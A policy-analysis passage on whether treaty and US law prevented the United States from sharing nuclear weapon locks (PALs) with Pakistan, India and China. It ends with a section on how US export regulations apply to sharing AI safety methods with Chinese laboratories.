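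## Pakistan and India after the 1998 tests

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Unlike China, they are non-nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, so American officials who opposed helping them had good reason to cite Article I. According to Sanger and Broad, Washington debated sharing security techniques with Pakistan at least twice, after its 1998 tests and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Atomic scientists favoured sharing, but officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that it would violate both the NPT and American law.

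### Why status mattered in 1998

The Indian tests surprised the U.S. government. In the opening chapter of *Engaging India*, posted online by Brookings (2016), Strobe Talbott recalls that when the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau asked how the department had learned of the explosion, her deputy told her it was from CNN.

A few months later Talbott, then Deputy Secretary of State, published his refusal to concede nuclear-weapon status to the two countries. He could not have granted it under the NPT, because one government cannot amend the treaty alone. But if the United States had started treating Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state in practice, U.S. lawyers could more easily have argued that the ban on assistance no longer made sense for Pakistan, and Talbott's position ruled out that argument.

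Safety help also conflicted with what the Clinton administration wanted from the two countries. The Congressional Research Service lists five goals that the administration set after the tests, none of which was to make the weapons safer. India and Pakistan were to stop testing and join the test ban treaty, stop producing material for bombs, refrain from deploying their weapons, tighten their export controls, and reduce tensions over Kashmir and other disputes. The administration still hoped that Pakistan would give up its bombs, though Sanger and Broad say few people ever thought this realistic. Offering locks for the bombs would have suggested that the administration expected Pakistan to keep them.

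The Bush administration gave up hope that India and Pakistan would disarm. John Wolf, the Assistant Secretary of State for Nonproliferation, said in 2002 that pressing them to do so would not succeed. He wanted them to understand better "how to manage the dangers that the weapons pose." This shift removed one political reason for refusing to help with weapon safety, but the treaty still classed both countries as non-nuclear-weapon states.

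### The legal debate after September 2001

Some American officials feared that the Taliban would look for Pakistan's weapons once the United States invaded Afghanistan. In mid-October 2001, Secretary of State Colin Powell met President Pervez Musharraf in Islamabad. According to Wagner's *U.S. Offers Nuclear Security Assistance to Pakistan*, Powell offered to invite Pakistani officials to see how the United States ensured safety and security at home. The Pakistani foreign minister, Abdul Sattar, disclosed the offer on 1 November. Asked whether Pakistan had accepted, he replied, "who would refuse?" Fox News' *U.S. Helps Pakistan Secure Nukes* quotes Powell as saying that the United States would help with technical assistance "in any way that we can".

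Other officials were more cautious. The Arms Control Association (2001) reported in November that a State Department official denied that any talks had taken place. Another official said that domestic and international law could limit the kind of help the United States gave, and that the administration was "mindful" of its obligations under the Atomic Energy Act and the NPT.

Being mindful of a treaty is much weaker than concluding that it forbids something, and the stronger claim comes from later journalism. Steve Coll wrote about the administration's legal difficulties in *The New Yorker* in February 2006. In November 2007, Sanger and Broad reported that the administration had decided that legal restrictions prevented it from sharing permissive action links (PALs).

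Neither the officials' public remarks nor the newspaper report identifies which words of Article I the lawyers relied on. The Arms Control Association summarised the treaty as restricting help with "control over such weapons" for non-nuclear-weapon states. That phrase would have been a weaker basis than the word "manufacture" for refusing Pakistan a modern PAL, since Pakistan already controlled its own bombs. Sanger and Broad say only that the NPT bars nations from cooperating on weapons technology. This is too broad, because Article I allows such cooperation with Britain.

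Besides the lawyers' objections, some officials feared that a PAL would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, as others had feared with China. In Columbia Journalism Review's *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (2007), Coll describes a further concern that the United States, which was accusing Iran of breaking the NPT's rules, would lose leverage if it seemed to treat the same rules loosely in Pakistan. Even an arguable breach could have had this effect, so the concern would have counted against sharing PALs even if the lawyers had thought it probably legal to share them.

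### George Bunn's opinion

George Bunn helped draft the NPT as the top lawyer at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In December 2007, the Columbia Journalism Review published his opinion on whether the United States could lawfully have talked to Pakistan about how PALs work. He considered the treaty unclear on the point. But he said the Nuclear Suppliers Group "would never approve" such talks, and he was "reasonably confident" that other American laws and international agreements would also prohibit them.

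Bunn did not claim that Article I settled the matter. If one of the treaty's drafters could not say whether it covered this kind of help, the State Department's ruling was at best one defensible reading. However, he was speaking six years after the decision, and about conversations, so he might have been firmer about American engineers supplying a device to go inside a Pakistani warhead.

Bunn's point about the Nuclear Suppliers Group is less persuasive as a legal argument. The group's guidelines have little bearing on warhead locks, so such talks seem unlikely to come before it. He may have meant only that the other members would have objected if Washington had asked them, and they probably would have. His confidence about American law is easier to defend, because the Atomic Energy Act protects classified weapon data even in conversation.

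### What the lawyers allowed

Although the 2001 legal analysis included objections even to protective gear, the administration spent almost $100 million over six years on a classified programme to help secure Pakistan's warheads, nuclear material and laboratories. The programme paid for fences, surveillance systems, helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detection equipment, training in the United States, and a training centre in Pakistan.

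According to *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* (Lewis 2010), Sandia National Laboratories trained about 200 Pakistanis, who then trained others at home. The Americans also helped Pakistan develop a personnel reliability programme. The programme seems to have paid less attention to drinking, and more to personal finances and religious attitudes, than similar American help for Russia did.

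Reliability programmes and permissive action links (PALs) both guard against someone with access to a weapon using it without permission. American lawyers apparently accepted that the United States could help reduce that danger through training. Kerr and Nikitin (2007), in *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*, a briefing for Congress, report that American help also included best practices and "technical measures" that could help prevent unauthorised or accidental use, but they do not say what those measures were.

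The Columbia Journalism Review describes the legal limit as a "red line". Under this rule, the United States may often share equipment that has some use outside nuclear weapons, such as a radiation detector, but not equipment that only works in a weapon, even if it makes the weapon safer. The known equipment fits the rule well, since helicopters and night-vision goggles have many military uses, while a permissive action link (PAL) is useful only in a nuclear weapon.

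The rule, however, is a practical shortcut that does not appear in Article I. A precision machine tool has many civilian uses but could help a country manufacture bombs far more than a lock could. *U.S. Needs a Contingency Plan for Pakistan's Nuclear Arsenal*, published in the Los Angeles Times in October 2001, suggested a test closer to the treaty's wording. It proposed equipment, such as alarms and polygraphs for screening staff, that "did not directly assist" Pakistan's development or control of nuclear weapons.

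Because of Pakistan's conditions, the legal limit could not depend on where the equipment went. According to Lewis, Pakistan refused any intrusion it considered unwarranted, chose the technologies itself and insisted that its Strategic Plans Division, the military body that runs the arsenal, receive the equipment. The Americans therefore did not know whether a sensor ended up at a laboratory or next to a warhead. Their lawyers must have accepted some risk that ordinary security equipment would protect the weapons themselves, a risk that a strict version of the broad reading would not allow.

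### Did the United States help with PALs?

In February 2004, NBC's Andrea Mitchell reported in *U.S. program to protect Pakistan's arsenal* that American experts were helping Pakistan develop "secret authorization codes" for its weapons. The experts belonged to the U.S. Liaison Committee, which met at least every two months. NBC did not use the term PAL, but the Columbia Journalism Review thought specialists would recognise the description.

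Neither government confirmed the story. Dawn's *US helping protect N-assets* (2004) quotes a senior American official who said only that the two countries had discussed Pakistan's need to safeguard its technology and material. The next day, in Dawn's *Outside help in protecting N-assets denied* (2004), a Pakistani foreign office spokesman said that "No foreign cooperation is involved." This denial is poor evidence about PALs because it ruled out all foreign cooperation, and in late 2006 General Khalid Kidwai, who led Pakistan's nuclear safety effort, acknowledged "international" help.

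NBC made a stronger claim on 6 November 2007. Robert Windrem, who had produced the 2004 report, wrote that in 2003 the United States had secretly given Pakistani nuclear scientists "technology and training" to develop PALs. Twelve days later the *New York Times* published Sanger and Broad's account, in which the administration had decided it could not share the system. The newspaper had known details of the aid programme for more than three years but delayed publication at the administration's request.

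Other writers made the disagreement look sharper than it was. Kerr and Nikitin, writing between the two articles, said that some press reports described the United States as providing Pakistan with PALs. But Windrem had written that Americans helped Pakistani scientists *develop* PALs, which does not necessarily mean supplying them. Lewis wrote in a blog post that the *Times* article "definitively" answered whether the United States had shared PAL technology, and that the answer was no.

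Windrem later told the Columbia Journalism Review that several American and Pakistani sources had described "table top" discussions of the mechanics and logic of PALs to him. A former high-ranking CIA official had confirmed the assistance to him two days before the *Times* article appeared. If this is right, both accounts can be mostly true, since American experts could have talked to Pakistani scientists about locks while the administration refused to supply a lock or its design. The evidence for talks is reasonably good, though it depends on unnamed sources. The evidence that Americans supplied hardware is weak, because Windrem described only discussions.

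The available information about Pakistan's devices also suggests that it did not receive a modern American lock. Pakistani officials have called their system the "functional equivalent" of PALs, and former officers said that Pakistan had developed it without assistance. Lewis thinks it probably consists of coded controls that let a crew arm a weapon from the cockpit or the missile launcher. Someone who stole the weapon might be able to bypass such controls. Lewis inferred this design from brief public descriptions, and his conclusion doesn't rule out earlier discussions with Americans.

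### Ideas and technologies

Officials told Sanger and Broad that the United States had shared "ideas" about weapon safeguards but not "technologies." They did not name a country or a date, so it is unclear from their remark whether Pakistan was one of the recipients. The distinction also does not settle whether the sharing was legal, because Article I and the Atomic Energy Act can both cover advice as well as hardware.

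Windrem called the distinction "basically a semantic argument". In his view, a country that can build a nuclear weapon can easily make a PAL, so explaining the idea is almost as useful as supplying the device. That may be true of a simple coded switch, but it is less plausible for a modern PAL, because the difficult part is burying the switch deep in the weapon where an attacker cannot disable it. Pakistani engineers who understood that goal could still need years to work out how to achieve it.

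Legally, it matters more whether the Americans shared only general public information or gave advice that drew on American secrets or concerned a particular Pakistani weapon. The table-top discussions could have involved either. The Congressional Research Service thought that India and Pakistan had probably already exhausted the public information on PALs. If so, public information would have taught the Pakistanis little, and a useful discussion would probably have come close to the legal limits. American experts might still have helped lawfully by explaining why published features mattered or how to organise the handling of codes.

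Lewis mentions two other ways of getting information to Pakistan. The United States could declassify more about its safety and security features, or it could share the information with a country such as China or France on the understanding that Pakistan would get it too. Declassification would satisfy the Atomic Energy Act but release the information to everyone. The indirect route seems legally weaker, because Article I's ban on assisting "in any way" would have little effect if a state could avoid it by using an intermediary. Lewis saw no need to give Pakistan detailed PAL designs.

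### Pakistan's reasons for refusing

Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let the United States disable their weapons. They could hardly have ruled this out by inspecting the lock, since opening it might damage the features that made it secure. If they used it without opening it, they would depend on a foreign government during a war. Their suspicion applied mainly to hardware, because Pakistani engineers who built their own lock from general advice would know what was inside it.

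Negative guidance of the kind American officials had discussed with France would have required Pakistani engineers to describe their own designs. French experts apparently revealed a good deal about their weapons in similar exchanges, but Lewis thinks Pakistan's leaders would have been reluctant to disclose such details or even to make their weapon scientists available. Pakistan also feared that the Americans wanted to locate its weapons so that they could disable them if necessary.

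American officials gave Pakistan some grounds for this fear. When asked at her confirmation hearing in January 2005 what would happen to Pakistan's weapons after a radical Islamic coup, Condoleezza Rice said that the United States had noted the problem and was "prepared to try to deal with it." Pakistan had already moved its weapons to at least six secret new locations in 2001, according to a report cited by Kerr and Nikitin. Musharraf also said that protecting Pakistan's nuclear and missile assets was one reason he sided with the United States against the Taliban.

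Accepting help openly would also have been politically damaging. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, warned that direct, substantial aid could embarrass the Pakistani government, whose opponents could say the United States was trying to gain control of the country's weapons. Musharraf told an interviewer that Pakistan allowed no "foreign intrusion" in its facilities. But according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*, he said in 2009 that Pakistan had given State Department experts insight into its command and control and its procedures for safety and security at nuclear sites.

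Pressing Pakistan to accept more help could have made its weapons less safe. Lewis argues that if Pakistani officials thought American consultations had exposed the sites where they store the weapons in parts, they might assemble and disperse the weapons early in a crisis with India. Fairly junior commanders would then hold the weapons, which would be easier to steal or fire without permission. This partly supports Pakistan's limits on access, even if it should have accepted American advice on locks.

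### How little is known about India

Very little is on record about safety help for Indian weapons. No public account seems to describe India asking for PALs or the United States offering them. The debates Sanger and Broad describe were about Pakistan. Congress's 2002 policy of encouraging better protection applied to both countries, but it does not show that officials made India a specific offer.

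The contacts that the Congressional Research Service reported were about other subjects. Indian experts attended a Sandia course on physical protection in May 2002, and an American delegation visited India in 2003 to discuss reactor safety. India was reluctant to look as if it needed help and had avoided the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation programmes since the 1980s, except at the regional level. Pakistani officials repeatedly insisted that their arsenal was secure, while India said nothing publicly about its own.

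American worries about terrorism and unstable government centered on Pakistan, which may explain why India received less attention. Article I applies equally to both countries, so if it forbids American engineers to fit a lock to a Pakistani bomb, it also forbids the same help to India. But nobody is known to have asked for a ruling on weapon safety help to India, so there is no known ruling to compare with Pakistan's.

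### The civil nuclear agreement with India

The United States had to apply Article I to India when it negotiated an agreement in the 2000s that allowed American companies to supply India's civilian nuclear industry. Clifton (2010) reports that critics thought the agreement violated the NPT by helping the nuclear programme of a country outside the treaty. They made the same charge against China's plan to sell Pakistan two reactors.

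That charge overstates what the treaty forbids. Article III bars countries from supplying nuclear material and equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards. This implies that they may supply a state outside the treaty if they meet that condition, as they can with fuel for an inspected Indian power reactor.

Critics had a stronger argument that uranium imports would assist India's manufacture of nuclear weapons by freeing its own uranium for bombs. India had limited domestic supplies, which it needed for both electricity and weapons. For example, a country that mines 300 tonnes a year and uses 250 in power reactors has 50 left for weapons. If it imports 200 tonnes for the reactors, it can use up to 250 tonnes of its own uranium for weapons, even though none of the imported uranium enters a bomb.

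The Bush administration replied that it would supply only civilian facilities under safeguards and that nothing it supplied would add to India's weapons stockpile. That covers where the imported fuel goes, but not what India does with the uranium it no longer needs for electricity. Some defenders of the agreement added that India already had enough uranium for the weapons it wanted. This does address the critics' argument, but it depends on a prediction about how many weapons India would want.

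Both this agreement and the refusal to share PALs can be lawful if Article I is mainly about items that go into weapons, but they are harder to reconcile if it is about effects. The table compares them and the fences for Pakistan under three possible tests.

| Test | Fence for a Pakistani weapon store | PAL for a finished Pakistani weapon | Fuel for an Indian civilian reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it help the country make more weapons? | Not directly | Not directly | Yes, by freeing domestic uranium |
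| Is it closely connected to the weapons? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the item have a use outside weapons? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What the United States decided | Supplied fences, without knowing every location | Refused | Agreed to allow supply |

Only the third test, the Columbia Journalism Review's "red line", matches all three decisions. It leads to an odd result under a treaty meant to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States may sell India fuel that could indirectly help it build more bombs, but it may not give Pakistan a lock for a bomb that already exists. Safeguards partly justify this difference, because inspectors can check that imported fuel stays in a civilian reactor, whereas Pakistan would never let anyone check what it had done with a PAL.

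The Indian agreement also made it awkward for Washington to enforce a strict reading against others. In March 2010 the Obama administration completed another arrangement with India on reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Clifton noted that when reporters pressed State Department officials that June about China's reactor sale to Pakistan, the officials avoided taking a strong position.

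## Whether the law decided the outcome

Article I allows the United States to help China with weapon safety and restricts the help it can give Pakistan, yet Washington refused locks to both. In the 1990s it did work with Russia on warhead safety, although Russia was no more an American ally than China was. An explanation of these decisions has to fit all three countries.

The simplest explanation is that the law stopped the help. Writers in the early 1990s instead described officials weighing advantages and disadvantages, with the law as one disadvantage among several, or as a respectable reason for a refusal that officials preferred anyway. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gave more importance to the scientists. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), he argued that countries transfer complex safety devices only when their weapon scientists trust each other, as American and Russian scientists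 came to do after the Cold War.

### How much the law can explain

Article I allowed help to China, so it cannot explain why China was turned down. Officials who obey the law will refuse help that it forbids, but they may also refuse help that it allows, so knowing that help was legal predicts very little about whether they would give it.

The Atomic Energy Act explains the refusal of China better than Article I does, because it barred officials from giving a classified lock design to a country outside any mutual-defence arrangement. Russia was also outside any such arrangement, but it received help the Act did not restrict, namely unclassified exchanges and equipment that stayed outside the warhead. The United States is not known to have given Russia a classified lock design in the 1990s. China asked for locks, so part of the contrast between the two countries comes from comparing different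 kinds of help.

Unclassified talks on warhead safety are a fairer comparison, because the Act allowed them with either Russia or China. The United States signed an agreement for such talks with Russia in December 1994, but left the subject out of the laboratory exchange it had started with China that summer. Neither Article I nor the Act can explain that difference.

American officials shared far less with China than the law allowed. They came much closer to the legal limit with Pakistan, paying for protective equipment and training and perhaps discussing how locks work. The law is more likely to have affected the outcome where officials came close to its limit, so the legal explanation fits Pakistan better than China.

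### Costs and benefits

Steven Miller (1993), Gregory Giles (1993) and Peter Feaver (1992) wrote about helping new nuclear states make their weapons safer before the decision on Pakistan arose. They worried that such help might reward a government for building the bomb, and that safer weapons might encourage it to deploy them in riskier ways. Feaver described the second problem as an "always/never dilemma", in which leaders want their weapons always to work when ordered and never otherwise, but measures that serve one aim can hurt the other.

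Miller only partly fits this group, because he also thought the law was clear. *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996) quotes his view that giving nuclear weapons information or technology to a country that went nuclear after the treaty's 1967 cutoff would breach American obligations under the NPT, "even if inspired purely by concerns about safety and security". If officials shared this view, the treaty was a real reason for refusing Pakistan, whatever they thought about the drawbacks of sharing.

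Frketic and his co-authors, four American military officers on a fellowship at Harvard, disagreed with him. They proposed a checklist of five constraints for officials considering help to a new nuclear state: political impact, existing policy, funding, legislation and treaties. For each one, an official compares the help with the purpose of the constraint, then considers how other countries would react and what precedent the help would set. A blank last column is for the action that would remove or reduce the constraint. If a statute stood in the way, the official could word the proposal to respect its purpose or draft an amendment.

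The checklist treats a law much like a budget shortage, as an obstacle to work around if the help is valuable enough. The officers concluded that there was "no absolute legal impediment" to safety help, though in a particular case it might be too expensive or too politically damaging.

Their legal argument is weaker than this conclusion. They distinguished control that prevents a weapon's use from control that makes its use easier, and argued that Article I forbids help only with the second. A permissive action link (PAL) provides both kinds, since the right code unlocks the weapon. Their list of safety measures also includes insensitive explosive and fire-resistant cores, which a country can adopt only by remaking part of the warhead. On American law, they noted that the 1958 amendment opened Restricted Data to allies, but they rested their case on a 1994 law about export licences that does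 not extend that access to other countries.

Military officers at another college also treated the refusals as a choice. In *Safety, Security, and Stability*, Collins, Durham-Ruiz and colleagues (1995) wrote that the United States had refused technical help to countries building new arsenals and that "this policy should change". The word "policy" suggests they did not think the law had settled the matter. But this was a staff-college research paper based on open sources, so its wording is weak evidence of what lawyers had told the officials who made the decisions.

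Feaver and Niou (1996) modelled the choice formally in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*. They started from the observation that the nonproliferation rules, by denying countries critical materials, make it more likely that a country which builds the bomb anyway will have an unsafe arsenal. The United States can then keep condemning the programme, attack it, or give up on preventing it and help make it safe.

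In these models, the best option depends partly on American preferences. A "purist" government cares more about opposing the spread of nuclear weapons than a "pragmatist" one. The best option also depends on the other country's size, its closeness to the United States, its tolerance for risk and the stage of its weapons programme, which ranges from not yet having a usable weapon to full deployment.

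Feaver and Niou modelled American dealings with a small enemy such as North Korea as a signalling game, in which each side acts partly to influence what the other expects. An American government in this game has a motive to look like a purist even if it is not one. Citing a treaty when refusing help would serve this purpose well, because a legal reason reveals less about the government's preferences than saying it would rather not help. This is an inference from their model, and no document shows an American official reasoning this way about locks.

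Pakistan's and China's nuclear programmes were at different stages. Pakistan reportedly stored its warheads in parts, so officials could reasonably fear that locks would lead it to assemble and deploy them. China had been a nuclear power since 1964 and was recognised as one by the treaty, so American help would hardly have rewarded a newcomer. The worries in this literature therefore explain the refusal to help Pakistan much better than the refusal to help China. To explain the latter, a cost-benefit account has to include fears that the United States would lose secrets and that China would pass them on.

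The expected benefits to the United States also mattered. Soviet weapons had been aimed at the United States for decades, which the Congressional Research Service considered a compelling reason to help Russia secure them. Russia had also agreed to reduce its strategic arsenal, and the two governments broadly agreed about the danger. In the French case, Frketic and colleagues report that Henry Kissinger told a colleague that nuclear help was one way to improve relations with Paris. In the mid-1990s the Clinton administration was negotiating to share sensitive computer codes with France, and said that close ties were essential to French support for a test ban treaty. The same administration refused to provide locks to China. The comparison is imperfect because France was a NATO ally and could meet conditions in the Atomic Energy Act that China could not.

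The cost-benefit explanation is hard to test because it can fit almost any decision. Whether Washington helps a country or refuses, an analyst can conclude afterward that the costs and benefits favored that choice. The explanation can be tested only if someone names the costs in advance, or if a cost or benefit changes and the analyst can see whether the decision changes too.

Pakistan offers one such change. The attacks of September 2001 made the security of Pakistan's weapons a more urgent concern, and Washington began paying to protect them but by most accounts still refused to share PALs. If the law firmly barred sharing PALs, one would expect that refusal to continue even as the benefits of helping grew. But Washington also still feared revealing American designs, so this history cannot show whether the law or that fear explains the refusal.

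### Trust between weapon scientists

In Ding's theory, how a safety technology can be shared depends on how complex it is. Officials can pass on a simple idea in a speech or an article, as the Kennedy administration did when it publicised the existence of coded locks. A complex device has to fit the recipient's own warhead, so the engineers on both sides must talk about how it works and what can go wrong. The Americans have to explain enough to be useful without giving away weapon secrets, and the foreign engineers have to describe the problem without exposing weaknesses in their country's arsenal. Scientists who have worked together for years are better able to judge what they can safely say.

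Ding used archives and 20 interviews to compare four American decisions, classifying each by the complexity of the technology and the strength of technical ties between the two countries. The Soviet Union learned of the lock in the early 1960s, when the ties were weak but the idea was simple. Russia received more complex help in the 1990s, when the ties were strong. China and Pakistan, which had weak ties with American weapon scientists, wanted complex technology and did not get it.

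Ding calls the NPT "not decisive". The best support for this judgement is the comparison between Russia and China. Both are nuclear-weapon states, so Article I treats them alike, but Washington gave warhead safety help only to Russia. Pakistan is the only one of the four to which the ban on assistance could have applied. The ban therefore cannot explain why Washington refused both China and Pakistan, though it may still have decided the refusal to Pakistan.

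For each of six decisions, the two columns on law show whether the help was lawful, and the last two columns show what each theory predicts. The last column applies Ding's theory to each item and does not report his own verdicts.

| Help considered | What happened | Article I | Atomic Energy Act | Costs and benefits | Trust between scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s: idea of a lock | Shared | Not yet in existence | Lawful if unclassified | Share, because it cost little | Share, because it was simple |
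| Russia, 1990s: unclassified warhead safety exchange | Shared | Lawful | Lawful | Share, because the danger was great | Share, because ties were strong |
| China, 1990s: lock or its classified design | Refused | Lawful | Forbidden | Refuse, if fear for secrets outweighed fear of accidents | Refuse if complex, share if simple |
| China, 1990s: unclassified warhead safety exchange | Left out of the laboratory exchange | Lawful | Lawful | Refuse, if officials feared spying | Refuse, because ties were weak |
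| Pakistan, after 2001: fences and training | Supplied | Lawful on a narrow reading | Lawful if unclassified | Share, because the danger had grown | Share, because it was simple |
| Pakistan, after 2001: modern lock | Refused, by most accounts | Forbidden inside a new warhead | Forbidden | Refuse, if officials feared deployment or loss of secrets | Refuse, because ties were weak |

Most of the help in the table was lawful, and most of it went ahead. The exception, the unclassified exchange with China, is the strongest evidence against a purely legal explanation. Ding's theory and a cost-benefit account that includes the fear of spying both fit that case.

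### Difficulties with Ding's account

The lock China requested may have been simpler than the theory requires. Chinese scientists told Danny Stillman that they wanted older PAL technology, and the oldest American locks were mechanical combination locks. By Ding's reasoning, sharing a simple lock should not have needed much trust. The theory can still explain the refusal if the Chinese wanted something deeper inside the warhead, but the published accounts do not describe the device they wanted.

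It is also debatable how weak the ties with China were. Hecker describes contacts that began well before China asked for locks. Ray Nix of Los Alamos and the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia were in the same research group in Copenhagen in 1964. Yang visited Los Alamos in July 1978 with a delegation of twelve Chinese scientists and later became the main link between the laboratory and China's weapons programme. In January 1979 Harold Agnew, then the laboratory's director, had dinner in Washington with a physicist he knew as K. C. Wang. Agnew did not know that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb.

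These relationships were real, and one of them led to Agnew's visit to the Chinese test site. But the visitors to Los Alamos in 1978 and 1979 discussed nuclear physics, fusion, reactors, and solar and geothermal energy, and the laboratory kept them away from classified work. Physicists can come to trust each other through such contact without gaining any practice in discussing warheads legally. If Ding's "technical ties" means that kind of practice, China's ties were weak, but they were stronger than he allows if it means acquaintance and goodwill.

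A more serious problem is that weak ties between American and Chinese scientists may have been a result of the decision to keep China at a distance, as well as a reason for it. Contacts grew when the two governments wanted them to. Scientific exchanges tripled in 1979, the year the United States and China established formal diplomatic relations, and President Carter's national security adviser had already used scientific cooperation to bring the governments closer. In the 1990s, the scientists had little chance to build trust on warhead safety because officials kept the subject out of the new laboratory exchange.

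Law could have affected the outcome through the ties in the same way. Under the Atomic Energy Act, American weapon scientists risk prosecution if a conversation strays into Restricted Data, which discourages the frank talk that trust depends on. Pakistan's position was worse because its status under the NPT gave officials a reason to avoid contact with its weapon scientists, and American sanctions cut off most military aid from 1990. If these rules kept relationships from forming, treating weak ties as the cause and rejecting law as an explanation understates the law's effect.

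However, the Act cannot fully explain the difference in ties. It applied to Russian scientists as much as to Chinese ones, and the American laboratories still built working relationships in Russia. These began with seminars in 1993, more than a year before the governments signed the agreement on warhead safety, and this order supports Ding's argument. Politics also mattered, since Congress had in 1991 funded help to secure the Soviet arsenal, and the State Department approved the seminars.

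RAND's 2025 commentary on AI, *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, also concludes from the history of PALs that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. But contact was not enough to sustain cooperation with Russia. The warhead safety exchange was shrinking by 2003, although the scientists had known each other for about a decade. Trust may be necessary for complex help, but the Russian case shows that governments can let the help lapse while the trust remains.

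Four cases are also too few to separate causes that tend to occur together. China and Pakistan both had weak ties with American weapon scientists, and American officials feared for nuclear secrets in both cases. Only Pakistan was outside the NPT, so the comparison can't show what Washington would have done for a state outside the treaty whose scientists it trusted. India and Israel could serve as test cases if records of their requests, or of American offers, became public.

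Interviews have their own bias, because people are likely to remember their own part as important. A laboratory scientist saw the friendships and seminars, while a government lawyer saw the memoranda. Twenty interviews that include both groups can correct for some of this, but they cannot replace the classified papers, which would show what officials argued at the time.

### Telling a binding rule from a convenient one

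A transfer can fail for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Suppose the law had allowed the United States to give Pakistan a modern lock for its nuclear weapons. American designers might still have objected to revealing how it worked, and Pakistan might have turned it down for fear of a hidden kill switch. If either objection would have stopped the transfer anyway, the law did not decide the outcome, though it could still have been a binding rule that officials took seriously.

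Lack of demand has ended other proposals. According to an article by Dan Caldwell that Frketic and colleagues quote, American negotiators were prepared to tell the Soviet Union more about PALs during talks on preventing nuclear accidents, but the Soviets showed no interest. Britain apparently saw a demonstration of American PALs and chose not to adopt them, a decision that neither law nor distrust explains. Lack of demand was plainly not the problem in China's case.

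A declassified legal opinion on Pakistan would be the most direct evidence, and its date would matter as much as its conclusion. If lawyers wrote it before the administration had settled its policy, and officials who wanted to share locks then dropped the idea, the law probably decided the outcome. If officials had already decided to refuse and then asked for legal support, the law was at least partly a convenient justification. The opinion should also show whether the lawyers looked for lawful alternatives, such as a general talk or a simple lock fitted outside the warhead, as lawyers usually do when they are trying to make a policy work.

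The administration paid for fences in Pakistan even though its legal analysis had raised objections to protective gear, so legal doubts evidently did not stop it when it wanted to help enough. This does not prove that it could have done the same for locks, because the legal case against a fence is much weaker than the case against a device inside a warhead.

If Congress had refused a request to change the law, that would also be strong evidence that the law stopped an administration that wanted to help. The President cannot simply waive the mutual-defence condition in the Atomic Energy Act, so an administration that wanted to give China a classified lock design would have had to ask Congress to amend the Act or approve a new international arrangement. No such request appears in the published accounts. This is only weak evidence that officials were unwilling to help, because they may not have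 asked for something they expected Congress to reject.

Washington did make that effort for India's civilian nuclear programme, winning exceptions from Congress and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The comparison suggests that American governments will try to change nuclear rules when they expect a large enough benefit, though a civilian trade agreement was easier to defend than help with a warhead would have been.

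Officials did not use the 1994 amendment soon after Congress passed it, which also suggests that the ban on sharing Restricted Data with non-allies was not the main thing holding them back. The agreement with Russia that December covered only unclassified information, and the exchange with China did not address weapon safety. This evidence applies only to less sensitive help, because the amendment probably did not cover PALs.

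For China, the most useful document may be the Energy Department's reply, if it ever wrote one, to Siegfried Hecker's 1994 proposal for a joint programme that included weapon safety. A reply citing the Atomic Energy Act would support the legal explanation, although the Act did not forbid unclassified talks. One citing espionage or China's links with Pakistan would support the cost-benefit explanation. Doubts that American and Chinese scientists could discuss warheads without revealing too much would be good evidence for Ding's explanation.

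## How US export controls apply to AI safety methods

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main legal constraint on an American laboratory that wants to help a Chinese one test or restrain an AI system. No treaty like the NPT forbids helping other countries with AI, and no law makes AI research secret from its creation, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapon data. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the EAR. It can change the regulations without asking Congress, and it changed its approach to AI several times between January 2025 and November 2026.

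### What counts as an export

Under the August 2026 version of BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sending an item out of the United States in any manner is an export, so emailing a file to Beijing counts. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a *deemed export*, which BIS treats as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a California laboratory shows unpublished source code to a Chinese employee on a work visa, it has exported the code to China. US permanent residents are not foreign persons under these rules.

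A release can happen without anyone sending a file, such as when a foreign visitor inspects something that reveals the technology or when two people discuss it informally.

The EAR apply to everything in the United States and to American items anywhere in the world. A British institute that received an unpublished testing tool from an American company could need an American licence to pass it on to a Chinese laboratory.

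An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. The Commerce Control List covers items, such as advanced chips, that BIS controls for particular reasons. Everything else subject to the EAR is classed as EAR99. Exporters can normally send EAR99 items to China without a licence, unless the recipient is on a restricted list or they know of a forbidden use, such as making biological weapons. The control list has no entry for AI safety methods as such, so most of them would be EAR99. A test of a model's hacking ability might be an exception if it included working tools for breaking into computers, because the list covers some such software.

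### Technology, software and the numbers in between

The EAR define *software* as a collection of programs and *technology* as information necessary for activities such as the development, production or use of an item. Development includes design and prototype testing, so unpublished instructions for training a model to refuse dangerous requests could be technology for developing that model.

Information that fits neither definition is outside the EAR. A rule about which manager must approve a model's release, for example, probably contains no information about how to build the model. American and Chinese experts can therefore discuss a good deal of AI governance without a licence. A conversation about what companies should report after an accident need not include any technology. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025)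 compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries and found strong or moderate overlap on most of the risks they tracked, including unreliable systems and users' lack of information about them.

The *weights* of a model, the numbers it learns in training, are harder to classify. When BIS moved to control some of them in 2025, it listed them as technology. The classification matters for staff inside the United States, because a deemed export can involve technology or source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Letting a Chinese employee examine weights is therefore a deemed export if they are technology, but not if they are more like object code. The classification hardly matters for a file sent to China, since software and technology are both subject to the EAR.

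### What publication frees

Publishing a method usually takes it outside the EAR. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, unclassified technology or software counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting it on an open website or presenting it at a conference open to interested members of the public is enough.

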